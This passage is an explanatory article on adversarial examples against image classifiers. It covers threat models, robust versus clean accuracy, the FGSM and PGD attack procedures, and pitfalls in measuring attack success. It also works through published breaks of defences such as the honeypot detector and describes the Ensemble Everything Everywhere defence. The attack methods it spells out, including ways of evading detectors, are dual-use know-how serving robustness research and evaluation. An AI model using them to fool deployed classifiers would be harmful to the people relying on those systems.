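# What it means to break an adversarial-example defence, and why robustness claims are contested

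## What does a defence against adversarial examples claim?

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values, often by too little for a person to see, so that the classifier gives it a different label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that examples made for one network often fooled another with different layers or different training data. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with a panda that a network recognises and a copy that looks identical but that the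 network labels as something else.

A defence is a model, training method or added component that its authors say resists such alterations. Other researchers have often reported breaking these defences. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, said he had broken more than 30 published defences. Whether an attack breaks a defence depends on what the defence's authors claimed.

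*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes different reasons for wanting robust models. Some people face a real attacker, such as a malware author trying to get a malicious file past a detector. Others use attacks to measure robustness because random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

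### An example in numbers

MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel is a number from 0.0 (black) to 1.0 (white). Researchers who propose defences usually let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3, so a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker may change all 784 pixels at once, brightening some and darkening others. Carlini shows a handwritten 7 with every pixel brighter, with every pixel darker, and with a mixture of the two, and a person reads a 7 each time. The mixture looks like random speckle, but he picked it because it makes a simple classifier classify the image as a 0.

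The limit of 0.3 is the perturbation budget, written ε. Because it caps the largest change to any single pixel, it is a max-norm budget. In symbols, if x is the original image, y its true label and f the classifier, then x′ is an adversarial example when

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Many papers also require that the classifier got the original x right.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes do so much damage. It starts with a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.3, the sum grows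 by about 23.5, although each pixel changes by only 0.3. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so its effects mostly cancel out.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to produce the same effect. This fits one of their control experiments, in which networks trained with random noise still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without it.

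### The threat model

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. Without one, nobody can test the claim properly. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 0, and every defence would fail.

The attacker's goal is either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder, and a successful one also counts as a successful untargeted attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones. ImageNet, a large photo collection, has many closely related classes, so an untargeted attack on it may produce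 only an error of little interest, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman. For this reason, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used randomly chosen target labels for ImageNet in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole defended model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but can often send it inputs and observe its answers, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes only as the top label. Most of the disputed claims concern white-box attackers. Carlini and colleagues justify that choice with Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the opponent knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. A defence may draw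 fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Adding one fixed secret vector to the model's outputs would not be allowed, because an attacker could work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

The max-norm budget is the most common limit on changes to images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is usually 8 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some authors instead limit the Euclidean distance between the two images, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot. Neither limit describes real attackers well. A malware author, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but they think a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.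 That seems a fair reason to test against small changes, but passing such a test is little evidence that a model is safe in deployment.

### The form of the claim

With a threat model in place, the claim is a specific accuracy on a named dataset, at a stated budget, against a stated class of attackers. Athalye and colleagues recommend claims such as 90% accuracy under a max-norm budget of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access.

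The accuracy a defence claims under attack is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly when attacked. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs are unaltered. Readers need both, because a model that answers "cat" to every picture never changes its answer under attack but is useless. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that networks that were too small ended up predicting one fixed class when trained against a strong attack.

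Even successful defences usually reduce clean accuracy somewhat. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network that reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training. After training for robustness, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest attack, at the budget of 8. Later models do much better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a 2024 CIFAR-10 model with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its training data included an additional 300 million synthetic images.

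True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers measure accuracy "under attack", which covers only the attacks they tried, so the measured figure is equal to or higher than the true one.

### How an attack searches

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss function, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. During training, the gradient is used to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the image instead, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

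The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once. It computes the gradient at the original image, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

One step of FGSM cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. But FGSM relies on the direction computed at the starting point staying right all the way to the edge of the perturbation budget, and it often doesn't when the network's loss surface is curved. Goodfellow and colleagues meant the method to demonstrate their linear explanation of adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

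Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the direction again before each one:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the budget, or the valid range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value.
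5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

With a budget of 0.3, an MNIST pixel whose original value is 0.20 can range from 0 (black, the lowest possible value) to 0.50. If the random start puts it at 0.35 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it reaches 0.50 after 15 steps of 0.01, and clipping holds it there unless the gradient changes direction. The attacker can also repeat the procedure from other random points and keep any result that the model misclassifies.

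These settings make a visible difference. Mądry and colleagues attacked one robustly trained MNIST network in several ways, all white-box and all with a budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row. An author who stopped at FGSM could have reported a robust accuracy more than six points higher than the last figure.

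Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. But their evidence came from networks with informative gradients, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking.

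Adaptive attacks exist because an attacker who knows about such an obstacle can work around it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, making full use of that knowledge and restricted only by the threat model. For example, if a defence compresses each image before classifying it, an adaptive attacker accounts for the compression when computing how to change the pixels. If the authors then alter the defence, the attacker has to consider the altered version. Tramèr and colleagues add that defence authors often reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without asking how to change it for the new one.

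### What defences do

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) went through ten years of preprints and picked out 211 distinct defences with public code. They write that most defences train the model on adversarial examples, detect and reject them, or try to clean the input.

Adversarial training is the simplest to describe. At each training step, the computer attacks the current network, then updates the weights so that the network gives the altered images their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, giving clean and altered images equal weight, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The weakness, as Mądry and colleagues later showed, is that at large budgets a network can learn to handle the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD. They therefore trained on PGD examples. Formally, they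 looked for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. The method takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven PGD steps per training image, which means seven extra gradient computations before each weight update. It also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

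A detection defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs. One proposal measures how far an input lies from its neighbours, on the theory that adversarial examples have unusual surroundings. To beat a detector, an attacker must alter an image so that it passes the test and is also misclassified. A detector that rejects many ordinary images looks very robust, so a paper proposing one must also report the share of clean inputs it rejects.

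Purification and other preprocessing defences change the image before classification to try to remove the attacker's alterations. Simple methods include JPEG compression, cropping and random resizing. The more elaborate PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what typical training images look like, to replace each input with a nearby, more probable image. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. Some defences fit none of these groups. For example, k-Winners-Take-All changes the network's internals so that each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers also combine methods, most often by adding adversarial training to another defence.

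### One counterexample per image

Whatever the method, the claim for a single image is that no permitted change to it makes the model wrong. An attacker can refute that by showing one change that does. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry between attacking and defending, and Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guidelines, call robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason.

The defender cannot test every permitted image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). A budget of 8 allows each number up to 17 values, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 permitted images around one photograph. A PGD run of 20 steps tries about 20 of them. If the gradient is informative, these are good candidates, but a run that finds no adversarial example is still only evidence about the images it tried.

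The headline figure is harder to refute. A claim of 90% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images allows for 1,000 errors, including the model's mistakes on unaltered images, so a single adversarial example doesn't contradict it. The attacker has to push the total past 1,000, with a separate altered picture for each image the model would otherwise get right, but can use a different attack on each one. If the attacker falls short, the true robust accuracy may still be below 90%. Only a certificate, a proof that the model classifies a given image correctly under every permitted change, can rule out a successful attack on that image.

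## How is an attack's success measured?

The true robust accuracy of a defence is a definite number, but in most cases nobody can compute it. With x, y and f again standing for the image, its label and the model,

true robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of [ min over permitted x′ of 1{f(x′) = y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. A single permitted image that fools the model is enough to make the minimum 0. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, note that computing this number exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, which means that no known method stays practical as the problem grows.

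### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

An attack A takes each test image and returns one altered image, A(x). What a paper reports is

accuracy under A = average over (x, y) of 1{f(A(x)) = y}.

If A respects the budget, A(x) is one of the images that the minimum in the first formula ranges over. The first formula therefore gives a value no higher than the second for every test image, and also on average. This means the accuracy measured under any such attack is at least the true robust accuracy, even if the attack is useless. In AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that asks language models to attack published defences, Carlini and colleagues note that returning the images unaltered leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%.

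Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast error rates measured under attack with those from ordinary testing. The error rate on a random sample of clean images can be too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. The error rate under an attack is biased downwards because the attack can miss adversarial examples, and correcting this bias requires a better attack rather than more test images.

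They call the gap the model's "obscurity" to the attack, and it can be very large. One denoising defence for ImageNet kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack in its original evaluation and 0% under theirs, with a budget of 2 steps on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so in this case the gap is exactly 75 points. (The result concerns white-box attackers. Uesato and colleagues credit the same defence with real progress against attackers who cannot see the model.)

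Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, since every image with a valid proof counts towards the true figure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a proven minimum of 93.32% and a measured accuracy under attack of 93.96% for one MNIST network, so the true figure on that test set lies within a range of 0.64 points. Most defences come with no such proof, which leaves only the upper bound from attacks.

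### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 4 to 8.

| | Images 1–3 | Image 4 | Images 5–8 | Images 9–10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | fooled | fooled | correct | correct | 60% |
| Attack B | correct | fooled | fooled | correct | 50% |
| Either attack | fooled | fooled | fooled | correct | 20% |

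An author who reported the stronger attack would write 50%, although the two attacks together had already produced adversarial examples for eight of the ten images. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best attack for each image separately and then averaging over the images:

average over (x, y) of [ min over attacks a of 1{f(a(x)) = y} ].

Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack still gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but this bound is never looser than the one from any of those attacks alone. The measure is also fair to the defender, because a white-box attacker can run every attack on a copy of the model and use whichever altered image works.

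An evaluator can't calculate the combined accuracy from the 60% and the 50% alone, and so has to keep each attack's result for every image. The combined accuracy could be anywhere from 10% (if the two attacks fooled the model on entirely different images) to 50% (if B fooled it on every image that A did).

Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model from 2019 with the four attacks that make up AutoAttack, which separately left accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77%. When they counted an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks fooled the model, accuracy was 26.93%. Averaging the four figures would have given 48.8%, almost 22 points too high. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the known faults of an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC.

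Often the combination changes very little. On another model in the same table, the best single attack left 59.54% accuracy and all four together left 59.53%. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues also say that the strongest attack alone usually comes close to the per-image worst case, but they still recommend the per-image figure. Running the attacks in sequence can limit the extra computation, as in AutoAttack, which gives each attack only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

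### What the percentage is a percentage of

Attack papers tend to report a success rate where defence papers report an accuracy, and the two don't always add up to 100%. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 400 after it, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 40%. A success rate that counts only the 800 images the model first got right would be 50%, so the success rate and the robust accuracy would add up to 90%.

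| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on images first classified correctly | 400 of 800 | 50% |
| Errors that the attack added, over all images | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Total error under attack | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |

All three figures describe the same experiment, and an author could call any of them the attack's success, though the first is the usual choice. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed converts the first figure back to robust accuracy, here 80% × 50% = 40%.

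Choosing between attack success rate and robust accuracy can change which defence looks better. If one model has 90% clean and 45% robust accuracy, the attack succeeds on half of the images the model first classified correctly. If another has 60% clean and 36% robust accuracy, the attack succeeds on 40% of them. The second model looks better by success rate, even though it classifies fewer images correctly under attack.

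Athalye and colleagues encountered this problem with a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. The paper proposing the defence reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, but counted only images that the model had first classified correctly. The undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used had 78% accuracy on clean images. If the defended model's clean accuracy was similar, its accuracy under attack over all images would be about 26%.

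Papers also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues mention that some accept any altered image whose label differs from the one the model gave the original. Under that rule, the 200 images that the model already had wrong can also count as successes. If the attack changed the model's label for 150 of them, the author could report 550 successes in 1,000, even though the model might now label some of those images correctly.

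The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. If the model gives a different wrong label, the attack fails, but the model's answer is still wrong. Of 100 attacked images, the model might give 30 the target label, 50 another wrong label and 20 the correct label. The targeted success rate is then 30% and the model's accuracy is 20%. Athalye and colleagues avoid ambiguity by reporting both figures for their ImageNet attacks.

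Although an untargeted attack is easier in principle, Carlini and colleagues explain that targeted attacks sometimes find examples that untargeted ones miss. Most untargeted attacks lower the score of the right label, while targeted attacks raise the score of a particular wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can therefore target each one in turn and keep any example that works. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of one PGD variant on 36 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version reduced accuracy further on 35 of them, by up to 12.48 percentage points more. Part of the advantage may come from the number of attempts, since the targeted version aimed at nine labels per image and the untargeted one had five random restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted version mostly did better.

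### Sampling error

The upper-bound argument holds exactly for the images that the evaluator tested. A claim about other images of the same kind also carries ordinary sampling error, which can go either way. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is roughly

± 2 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 3 points with 1,000 images, 10 points with 100, and 1 point with CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000. Samples of 1,000 are common when attacks need a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 images for ImageNet, and AutoAdvExBench uses 1,000 to score every attack.

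Suppose a paper claims 53% robust accuracy and an attacker measures 50% on 1,000 different images. The attack may be no stronger than the paper's own, because the gap could come from the choice of images. Testing the same model on the same images removes this uncertainty, since each additional image on which the attack succeeds corrects the original count. Attackers who want to show a small drop in robust accuracy therefore have good reason to ask for the exact test images.

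### Accuracy at more than one budget

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the perturbation budget at which it was measured. Athalye and colleagues' summary of nine defences lists 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training at a budget of 0.031, and 15% for a variant called cascade adversarial training at 0.015. At 0.015 the original method keeps more than 70%, so the gap between the two methods at the same budget is much wider than the 32 points between the listed figures.

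A plot of accuracy against budget prevents this misreading. An evaluator can draw it by searching for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest change is larger than that budget. If five images need changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07, the accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.031 and 20% at 0.05. PGD works with a fixed budget, so the evaluator has to run it again at each point or search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image.

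Some papers summarise the same information as the mean or median size of the smallest successful change. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for attacks without a budget, which should always eventually succeed, so their success rate is not a useful measure of the defence. The mean or median can still overstate robustness, because the smallest change an attack finds may be larger than the smallest one that exists.

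They also point out that accuracy at the far end of the curve is known in advance. With a max-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If an evaluation shows high accuracy at that budget, its attack is faulty.

### Detectors

An attack on a detection defence succeeds only if the same altered image fools the classifier and passes the detector, so the evaluator must check both on each image. If 60% of altered images fool the classifier and 60% pass the detector, the share that do both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

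The result also depends on the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of clean images it rejects. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting a ROC curve for such defences, which shows this rate at each rejection threshold. An attack result applies to one point on that curve. At a stricter threshold, the attacker should get a new attempt, because the earlier altered images were not designed to pass it.

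Athalye and colleagues tested the detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. Its designers had told them it was not meant as a defence, but had also reported that their own attempt to evade it succeeded 0% of the time. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier would misclassify with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the altered images, almost the same share as for clean images (98%, a false-alarm rate of 2%). From these figures, roughly 95% of the altered images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

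### Randomised defences

Some defences draw random numbers each time they classify an image, and the same altered image may fool the model on one occasion and fail on the next. The minimum in the formula for true robust accuracy then needs a probability inside it:

average over (x, y) of [ min over permitted x′ of P(f(x′) = y) ].

An evaluator can estimate this from one draw per image or, with less noise, by averaging several. Others count an attack as successful if the model errs at least once in several tries, or only if it errs on every try. These rules give very different results. The table compares them for an altered image that fools the model on 30% or 90% of draws, assuming the draws are independent.

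| Rule for counting a success | Fools it on 30% of draws | Fools it on 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single draw | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong at least once in ten | 97% | almost 100% |
| Wrong ten times out of ten | 0.0006% | 35% |

The right rule depends on the threat model. Someone uploading a banned picture to a website may get ten tries and need only one success. The first row applies to an attacker who gets a single attempt. The last row is the hardest to meet, and Athalye and colleagues used it to show that their results did not depend on lucky draws. Against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, they brought accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, and to below 10% when they required ten errors out of ten. Against the random resizing defence, they met the ten-out-of-ten rule on every image, with a target label chosen in advance.

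Repeated tries can also overstate an attack's success. If a randomised model errs on 5% of draws for an unaltered image, ten tries will produce at least one error about 40% of the time with no attack. An evaluator who allows retries should therefore also report how often clean images produce an error over the same number of tries. Counting only the most successful of several attacks on each image has a similar weakness, because when results are noisy, that attack may have succeeded by chance. Croce and Hein dealt with this by choosing, for each image, the attack that did best on average over five runs.

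The result for a randomised defence can be reported as a mean with a standard deviation, for example 26.3% with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The standard deviation covers only the defence's own randomness. This defence was tested on 1,000 images, and the choice of images adds a margin of error of almost 3 points. RobustBench leaves randomised models off its leaderboard, partly because robust accuracy means something different for them.

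### How effort changes the figure

Evaluators save computing time by running attacks for fewer steps or on fewer images. Wang (2026) discloses doing both in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. The proposed defence adds to already robust networks a component that assigns an image to the class whose typical features are closest to the image's own. With one graphics card, Wang evaluated it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a fixed quarter of the test images, 40 attack steps instead of the standard 100, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks.

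Wang estimates that the resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. For example, Wang measured 74.1% for the 2024 model that the leaderboard lists at 73.71%. The claimed improvements on the two datasets range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so this difference is as large as the smallest of them.

Wang argues that the comparison remains valid because every model faced the same settings. That would be convincing if the weaker attack overstated every model's robustness equally. But the half-point estimate comes from models already on the leaderboard, and the paper says that the new component obscures gradients and makes the model's output change abruptly. Attacking such a model could easily take more steps than attacking the network it builds on. Wang attacked smoother stand-ins for the model to get around this, which helps but doesn't show that 40 steps were enough.

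Sampling matters here too, because a quarter of the test set is 2,500 images and an improvement of 0.4 points is 10 of them. Both models saw the same images, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many the new model gained (wrong before, right now) and how many it lost (right before, wrong now). If it gained 10 and lost none, the improvement is probably real. If it gained 60 and lost 50, chance could easily explain the difference. Wang reports the accuracies without those counts. The improvement of 5.6 points, or 140 images, is much less likely to be due to chance.

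Carlini and colleagues propose testing whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and checking whether it fools the model on more images. They expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget to stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They also doubt that many real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that if an attack takes ten seconds per image on one defence and one second on another, but reduces both to the same accuracy, the defence that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

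## When does an attack count as a break?

Researchers who call a defence "broken" may mean that its published accuracy is wrong, that its new component adds nothing to the underlying model, that its accuracy falls to chance or to zero, that one implementation failed, or that the idea behind it cannot work. A workable definition of a break is an attack within the defence's own threat model that brings robust accuracy materially below the published figure. This definition is undemanding, since an attack can meet it even if the defence keeps much of its robustness.

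### One defence, three attacks

Suppose a team puts a new purification step in front of an adversarially trained classifier that sorts images into ten classes. The classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 50%, which has held up against several years of attacks. The team claims that adding the purification step raises this to 70%. Someone else then attacks the combination on the same images and within the same budget.

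If the attack leaves 60% accuracy, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, so the published figure is too high. The purification step could still add up to 10 points, and the team could correct the figure and keep recommending the defence. A later attack might remove the remaining gain.

If the attack reduces accuracy to 48%, the purification step has no visible benefit, though it may do no harm either. The classifier alone scored 50% under earlier attacks. On 1,000 images the difference is 20 images, and those attacks may have missed that many. Adversarial training also lets the model classify nearly half of the images correctly under attack, where an undefended network would get almost none right. It is therefore misleading to call the whole model broken, although the word is fair for the purification step.

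If accuracy under attack falls to 0%, the whole model has failed, and the purification step has destroyed robustness that the classifier had without it. This could happen if the attacker can make the step replace a picture of a dog with one that the classifier takes for a cat. An accuracy of 0% is also worse than chance. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time under any attack, so a defended model that falls to 10% does no better than one that ignores the image. With 100 classes, that threshold is 1%.

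None of the three results shows that purification fails as an idea, because the attacker tested particular code with particular weights. If the 0% came from a programming mistake, the team can fix it and test again, but the repaired version is a new defence, and the team can't assume it has the 70% accuracy claimed for the old one. To draw a conclusion about purification in general, the attacker has to explain why the attack worked and show that every version shares the cause. Even that rarely proves the idea has failed, since the team can always propose another version.

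### Attacks outside the threat model

Suppose a team claims 70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, and an attacker reports 0% at 16/255. This shows how badly the defence does beyond its stated budget, which anyone thinking of using it would want to know, but it doesn't disprove the team's claim. Similarly, if the team assumes that attackers can see the classifier but not the detector that guards it, an attack that uses the detector's code shows how much the defence depends on secrecy without disproving the claim.

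An attacker can test a defence's claims by staying within the limits set in its original paper, and can also attack it at a standard perturbation budget so that readers can compare it with other defences. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) did both for four detection defences in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

Defence authors can't always dismiss an attack for exceeding the limits of their claim. If they reported, say, 70% robust accuracy without stating a perturbation budget or what the attacker knows, any limits they give later were chosen after seeing the attack. Readers then have little to judge the attack by except the usual practice for the dataset.

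A stated limit can also be implausible. Authors might assume that attackers never learn that the defence exists, or that they can't work out a secret that the model's behaviour gives away. If an attack succeeds because the attacker knows about the defence, the claim is still literally true, but people have little reason to care about it. If an attacker works out the secret by permitted means, the claim itself is refuted.

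### The honeypot defence

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed a detection defence that relies partly on such a secret. The defender deliberately plants a weakness in the network for each label. They pick a small pattern, such as five faint squares of 3 by 3 pixels, add it to some of the training images and give those images that label. The network learns to associate the pattern with the label, so an attacker who follows the gradient towards that label should arrive at an image that produces much the same activity inside the network as the pattern. The defender records the average activity for each pattern, called its signature, and rejects any input whose activity is too similar to a signature.

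With a pattern for every label, the detector caught about 94% or more of the images from each of six standard attacks while rejecting 5% of clean images. Those attacks treated the network as undefended, but Shan and colleagues write that a meaningful defence has to withstand attackers who know about it. Their basic threat model gives attackers the network's weights but not the detector. They also tested "oracle" attackers, who know the patterns and signatures, and used the results as a lower limit on the defence's effectiveness, so they could hardly have dismissed an attack for using that knowledge.

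Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an early implementation of the defence that Shan and colleagues had given him. He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. According to Carlini, the claimed AUC was at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive ones, which could make changes 6.3 times as large.

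Carlini's first attack optimised a weighted sum of two aims, fooling the classifier and reducing the similarity to the signature. It lowered the AUC to 0.46 within the original budget of 8/255. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why their results differed.

His second attack optimised for one aim at a time. While the classifier was still right, the attack pushed the image towards misclassification in a direction chosen to avoid making detection easier. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack used every step to evade the detector. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02. At a threshold that rejects 10% of clean images, it caught none of the adversarial ones.

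Both attacks used the real signature, but Carlini found that an attacker could estimate it instead. The defence makes typical adversarial examples resemble the signature, so an attacker can create many of them and average the activity they produce. Carlini reports that the second attack also broke the defence with this estimate. Keeping the signature secret therefore did not protect the network against anyone who had its weights. Shan and colleagues say the defender can replace the patterns and the detector if they leak, but an attacker with access to the new network could presumably make a new estimate.

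Carlini approached Shan and colleagues after a conference accepted their paper, and they included his attacks in the final version. They write that the attacks "effectively break" the base version of their defence, and they propose two modifications. The detector could compare only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can keep changing, and the defender could plant several patterns for each label.

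On MNIST, the attack that knows the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the base version. When the detector sampled 5% of the neurons, this fell to about 40%. Extra patterns made little difference to that attack, but with both amendments, the attack that estimates the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary. Even if they are confirmed, the amended defence lets through a far larger share of adversarial images than the 6% or so that got through in the tests with standard attacks.

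Carlini called the break partial because he did not analyse the amended version, but his attack on the base version was about as complete as a break can be. Bryniarski and colleagues later used a refined form of his second attack on CIFAR-10, against a version they describe as including the random sampling of neurons. At a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, all of their attacks produced the chosen wrong label without detection, compared with the 2% that Shan and colleagues had reported under the same limit. At a threshold that rejects half of clean images, Bryniarski and colleagues give a success rate of over 99.9% in their text and 93% in their table, but a detector that strict would be useless anyway.

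Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector. Closely related attacks defeated two versions of the honeypot defence, which is better evidence against the idea than Carlini's result alone, though it doesn't rule out a version that would work.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that later attacks weakened severely without bringing its accuracy to zero. It classifies an image in three steps:

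1. Make four copies of the image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels. Add random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, scale the copies back up, and give the network the whole stack.
2. Take a prediction from many of the network's layers as well as from the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final prediction mostly leaves the predictions of earlier layers unchanged.
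3. Combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which should stop any one layer or class from dominating. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each class.

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" tested three of its networks combined, without adversarial training, against AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. It reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, where the best model on RobustBench at the time had 42.67%. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

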